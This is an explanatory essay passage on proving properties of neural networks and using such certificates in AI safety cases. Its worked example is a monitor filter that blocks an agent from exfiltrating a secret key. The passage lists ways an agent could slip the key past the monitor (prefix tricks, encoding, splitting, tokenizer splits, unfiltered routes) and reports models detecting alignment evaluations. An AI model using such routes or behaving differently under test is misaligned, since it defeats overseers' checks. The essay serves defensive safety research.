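| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
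| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

More than half of the circuits that passed on samples failed on inputs very close to those samples. This is a reason to be wary of decompiled programs too, since their match accuracy is also measured on samples. Repairing the circuits adds at most about three components on average, but it takes a lot of time.

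A search that removes components one at a time can also stop too early. Suppose a network computes x₂ as x₂ XOR x₁ XOR x₁. Removing either copy of x₁ changes the answer, so the search keeps all three components, although removing both copies would leave the answer right. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under certain conditions. The main condition is that the circuit still agrees with the full network when the excluded components' values vary along with the inputs, over a region at least as large as the one over which the inputs vary.

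The theorems establish that a circuit agrees with its network near certain images, even if the network misclassifies them. They also require the network to have a fixed number of inputs, as does everything else α,β-CROWN proves.

### From four numbers to five

Gross and colleagues also proved accuracy bounds for longer lists. The cubic method gave 94.1% for the largest of 5 numbers, 91.4% for 10 and 88.4% for 20, each in under two minutes. Running the network on every list of 20 would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The proof method works for longer lists, but each length has its own separately trained network, so each theorem covers one network at one length. The four-number network cannot process a fifth number because it has no position vector for one.

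It is still possible to ask whether its mechanism would work on longer lists. Ignore position, and suppose that the head copies every number equally strongly, so the number with the most total attention becomes the answer. The hardest list has the largest number once and n − 1 copies of the number one below it. The largest number then gets a share of

> 3.44 / (3.44 + n − 1)

| Length n | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
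|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest number | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

At length four the largest number has just over half of the attention, and this idealized mechanism is right on all 16,777,216 lists. At length five it answers 8 instead of 9 for the list 9, 8, 8, 8, 8. A proof that it is correct at length four would therefore not have ruled out a failure at length five. A larger gap between the largest number and the others only moves the failure to longer lists. The mechanism works up to length 12 if the other numbers are two below the largest, and up to length 41 if they are three below.

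At length five, the failure barely affects average accuracy, because the mechanism is wrong only when a list contains four copies of one number and a single copy of the next. This is true of 315 lists out of more than a billion, or about one in 3.4 million. Errors become more common as lists get longer, reaching about 6% of random lists at length 200. In very long random lists, 63 and 62 occur about equally often, so the mechanism easily picks 63 and average accuracy tends to 100%. Yet the mechanism fails on at least one list at every length from five upwards. A proved accuracy of 0.9999 at length five would not rule out the failure there, whereas a certificate for all lengths has to rule out every such list.

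Gross and colleagues point out in an appendix that exhaustive checking can sometimes cover infinitely many inputs. The probabilities must be computable and the space of inputs must be compact, as the space of infinite bit strings is. If a program always reaches a yes or no after reading finitely many bits of such a string, it never reads past some fixed number of bits, so finitely many cases cover every string. Finite lists of every length don't form a compact space in the ordinary sense, and a program may need to read the whole list. One can still compute an average over all lengths to any precision, but very long lists barely affect it.

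An all-length proof needs a mechanism whose margin survives as the list grows. Multiplying the attention scores by ln n, as in Huang and colleagues' theory, would provide one. The ratio between neighbouring numbers then changes from e^1.236 to n^1.236. Take any number below the largest. It occurs at most n − 1 times, and each copy gets at most 1/n^1.236 as much attention as the largest number. Since

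> n − 1 < n^1.236

for every n, the largest number always wins. This short argument proves the idealized mechanism correct on lists of every length. The largest number's share never falls below 64%, so the proof could also tolerate a fixed amount of error in the copying, whatever the length.

Noise in the attention scores is a bigger problem, because the factor ln n multiplies it too. The inequality holds at every length only if the exponent is at least 1, so noise must not reduce the difference of 1.236 between neighbouring numbers by more than 0.236. The noise that Gross and colleagues measured can reach about 0.33 on this scale. If it reduced the difference by that much, the mechanism would fail on some lists of seven numbers.

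## What such a proof would add to a safety case

An all-length certificate is a theorem about a mathematical function, but someone deciding whether to release an AI system needs to know what will happen when people use it. The certificate can therefore support that decision only as part of a larger argument.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Six industries in the UK use safety cases to present evidence of safety. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI. The main claim is that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period of use is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. The developer writes the case, breaking this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. An evaluator, such as a regulator, then judges the case.

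Clymer and colleagues build a safety case in six steps. The developer defines the system and its setting, lists the unacceptable outcomes, and justifies any assumptions about the setting, for instance that outsiders can't steal the weights. The developer then splits the system into subsystems, estimates the risk from each one alone, and estimates the risk from their interactions.

Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, and a control argument is that it could not do so given the existing safeguards. A trustworthiness argument is that it would behave well even though it could do harm. A deference argument relies on the judgment of credible AI advisers. They expect developers to move through these in order as systems become more capable. They list formal certification among the trustworthiness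 arguments, but a proof about a safeguard can also support a control argument.

Safety cases for AI have since become an active field. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) adopted them as a research agenda in 2024. AISI researchers have written templates and sketches, including one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills and one for a control argument.

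### A filter for one secret string

One subsystem that Clymer and colleagues describe consists of a language-model agent and a classifier that monitors its outputs. Suppose the unacceptable outcome is the agent sending a secret access key out of the company. The classifier is a small recurrent network that reads every outgoing message one character at a time and must flag any message that contains the key. For brevity, let the key be "aab" and messages consist of a's and b's.

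A finite automaton with four states can do this. Its state records how much of the key the most recent letters match, or that the key has already occurred:

| State | Next letter a | Next letter b |
|---|---|---|
| no match | "a" | no match |
| "a" | "aa" | no match |
| "aa" | "aa" | found |
| found | found | found |

The third row is easy to get wrong. After "aaa", the last two letters still match the start of the key. A network that goes back to "no match" at this point flags "aab" and "baab" but misses "aaab", so an agent could get the key out by putting an extra a in front.

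Tests may not reveal this kind of mistake. Suppose a longer key begins with "abcabd" and a faulty filter misses the key only when "abc" comes directly before it. If testers insert the key into random text drawn from a 64-character alphabet, only about one test message in 262,144 will have "abc" directly before the key.

Now take a network whose memory holds four numbers, one for each state. When it reads a letter, it computes a new number for each state:

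> new number = 2·(sum of the numbers for all states that lead here on this letter) − 0.5

It then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. The network flags the message if the number for "found" is above 0.5 at the end.

The inductive invariant is that the number for the automaton's current state is at least 0.9 and the other three are at most 0.1. It holds at the start, where the numbers are 1, 0, 0 and 0. When the network reads a letter, the automaton's next state gets at least 2·0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3, which becomes 1. On any one letter, at most two states lead to the same state, so every other state gets at most 2·0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, which becomes 0. The invariant therefore holds after any number of letters, and the network flags exactly the messages that contain "aab".

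Training would not produce these exact weights, but even if every weight and constant is off by up to 0.05, the correct state still gets at least 1.19 before the cut-off and the others get at most 0.015. This also leaves room for a rounding error of up to 0.08 in each number. An ordinary verifier could check a trained network's own weights, because there are only eight combinations of state and letter.

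### What the certificate settles

No message, however long, gets the unaltered key past this filter. The agent can't succeed by adding text before or after the key, or by sending a message longer than any in the training data.

The certificate also avoids two weaknesses of testing that Clymer and colleagues describe. Rare inputs that cause a disaster, which they call black swans, may occur in use without ever coming up in tests. Under distribution shift, the inputs in use differ from those in the tests. To show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than one message in a million, testers need about three million random tests without a miss. If agents then send a billion messages, a filter that passed could still miss as many as a thousand. This estimate holds only if the agents' messages resemble the test messages. An average-case bound, such as those Gross and colleagues proved,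 depends on a similar assumption.

That assumption can't be used in a control argument, because its premise is that some models will use the best strategy available to them for causing harm. Normally a red team, a group that plays the attacker, has to find these strategies and show that the safeguards stop them. For messages that contain the key in plain form, the certificate makes this search unnecessary. The certificate holds however capable the agent is, whereas an inability argument gets weaker as models improve.

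### What it leaves open

The certificate supports only one claim in the safety case. The agent could still cause the unacceptable outcome in several ways:

| Part of the system | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Specification | The agent sends the key backwards, in code or in two separate messages |
| Tokenizer | The filter and the recipient divide the text into different symbols |
| Hardware | A chip rounds more coarsely than the proof allows, or a memory fault changes a weight |
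| Surrounding system | A message takes a route without a filter, or nothing blocks it after the filter flags it |
| Later changes | An update or fine-tuning (further training) replaces the certified weights |

The tokenizer matters because many networks read tokens rather than letters. The text "aab" could reach the network as one token, as "aa" and "b", as "a" and "ab", or as three letters. A 20-character key can be split in 2^19 = 524,288 ways, and its first and last tokens may include neighbouring characters. A proof about tokens covers the text only if the specification includes every split the tokenizer can produce.

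Fine-tuning is less of a problem if the certificate has a margin. The proof above still applies after an update that leaves every weight and constant within 0.05 of its ideal value. After a larger change, someone has to run the check again. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep investigating whether a safety case still holds and revoke approval if new evidence undermines it.

The proof's value depends on the size of the other risks. Suppose an evaluator estimates that the chance of a leak over a year is 0.2% from the filter missing the key, 0.1% from an unfiltered route and 1% from the agent encoding the key. The total is at most 1.3%. The proof removes the first risk, which lowers the total to at most 1.1%, still eleven times a threshold of 0.1%. The developer would gain more by making it harder for the agent to learn the key.

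### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes proofs that cover harm itself. In this approach, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work along these lines in 2024, with Dalrymple as programme director.

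Dalrymple and colleagues note that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. Above some level of risk or capability, they argue, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in safety. They think their approach could provide this evidence while remaining competitive with AI without such guarantees. Supporters add that the limited use of formal methods so far is a poor guide to their future use, because AI is becoming much better at mathematics and defenders will face more capable attackers.

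Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can describe the relevant parts of the world precisely enough for a proof to cover them. In one of Dickson's examples, engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain internal faults in the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. By one analysis, software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

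Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects over several years on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even a perfect simulation would need detailed data about the body to start from. It is also unclear what the specification for misinformation would be, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

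Dickson's last objection applies even to a finished proof. A user who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether it is running the model the proof covers. A certificate for the key filter has the same problem unless an auditor can inspect the running system.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, similarly objects that even with a proof within a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers spend the time working out what could go wrong and why, and also describes networks with a few billion parameters as far too large for verification tools. This is still broadly true of whole language models, but it doesn't rule out proofs about small components, such as the block that Mohsenvand certified beside a 7-billion-parameter model.

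A comment on Dickson's post objects that the post criticizes an extreme version of the proposals. Proving that arbitrary DNA is harmless may be hopeless, but proposals for safe DNA synthesis also include narrower goals, such as a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine is much closer to the key filter. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, someone can write it down exactly, and a proof can cover orders of every length. But the proof doesn't protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

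On present evidence, the critics are right that proofs won't soon guarantee good outcomes in the world. Their arguments are much weaker against a proof about a component whose task is exactly defined, as long as nobody presents it as a proof that the whole system is safe.

People often overstate how much undecidability matters here. The absence of an algorithm that works for every program doesn't prevent a proof about a particular one, as with C-RASP. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* argues from computability theory that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never takes an unsafe action. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, disputes popular accounts that took this to mean that complex AI systems can't be designed without unintended consequences.

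### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center has proposed heuristic arguments as a middle option between testing and proof. A heuristic argument uses a network's structure to estimate how likely the network is to fail. It treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them, and then the estimate is revised.

Suppose that a network's score for the right answer is 0.5 above the next best, but 10,000 small stray terms also affect this margin, each adding or subtracting 0.001. A proof that knows only their sizes has to allow for all of them pointing the wrong way, which gives an error of 10 and no guarantee. If their signs are independent and equally likely to be plus or minus, the total typically has a size of about

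> √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1

An error of 0.5 in the wrong direction is then five standard deviations from the average and has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. Measuring such a small probability would take millions of random tests, whereas a heuristic argument can estimate it from the weights.

An estimate that treats the stray terms as independent could supply a number for a claim in a safety case where a proof would be too loose to help. Gross and colleagues suggest such estimates for the noise in their networks. But the number is only as reliable as the assumption of independence. An agent that can choose its messages may find one that makes all the stray terms add up instead of partly canceling, and the true error is then 10.

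Errors can also accumulate on long inputs. If each letter adds another stray term to the sum, the typical error after a million letters is 1, twice the margin, so a favourable estimate at 10,000 letters doesn't hold for every length. The key filter prevents this accumulation by removing small errors at every step.

### Safety arguments in current use

Developers' arguments rely mostly on tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Nobody knows how to write either of these claims as a formula about a network's weights. A certificate would more easily support the claim that safeguards would probably prevent serious harm, since those safeguards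 include classifiers that block actions.

METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agree that the risk is probably low, but mainly because the models have limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also accepted a low estimate partly because of limited capabilities. This reason weakens as models become more capable, so developers will need stronger arguments based on control or trustworthiness.

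The evidence for those arguments is becoming harder to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that help monitors catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

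A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's audits looked for this by examining the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

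A proof about the weights doesn't rely on a sample of the model's behaviour, so the model can't undermine it by detecting tests and behaving differently during them. If M(x) = A(x) for every x, the equation holds whether or not x looks like a test. At present, this advantage is limited to components with an exact specification. A certified key filter works the same way whether or not the agent detects a test, but it provides no evidence about the agent's other behaviour.

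Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, so it is too early to talk of auditing them. A certificate would provide one such claim. An auditor could rerun the eight checks for the key filter without relying on the developer's judgment, but would still need access to the weights.

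### What AI-written proofs change

Formal proofs used to take experts a long time. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days, using 13 million lines of the Lean language and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents did it again in 28.7 hours, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. The agents used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. No researcher directed them during the run, but they started with 60 statements to prove, the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof.

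Making proofs easier to produce would remove much of the labour behind certificates that cover inputs of every length. Cai and colleagues derived their lists of cases by hand, and decompiled programs still need a proved error bound for every simplification. AI has already done some work of this kind; GPT-6 Astra wrote the eight proofs about Papazov and colleagues' extracted controllers. Reducing the labour matters especially for systems that change often, because each new set of weights may need a new proof.

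An evaluator doesn't have to read millions of lines, because Lean checks them. But someone has to read the statement. For the key filter it would be:

```
for every message w:
    flags(weights, w)  if and only if  contains(w, "aab")
```

The evaluator has to check that "weights" refers to the list of numbers in the deployed filter, that the definition of "flags" accounts for the machine's rounding, and that "contains" is defined as the safety case requires. If the definition of "contains" is wrong, a thousand agents could produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

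Fermat's Last Theorem suited this kind of work because mathematicians already agreed on its exact statement. Dickson expected AI to help more with proving than with modelling and specification, and the Fermat project is consistent with that. Better provers don't determine which messages are harmful, or how to state that an agent will not deceive its users.

Adding more agents also can't make a false claim provable. If a trained filter misses "aaab", the most they can do is find that message, which would still be useful to the developer. If the claim is true, they may find a proof quickly, but undecidability means that no search method will find one for every correct network.
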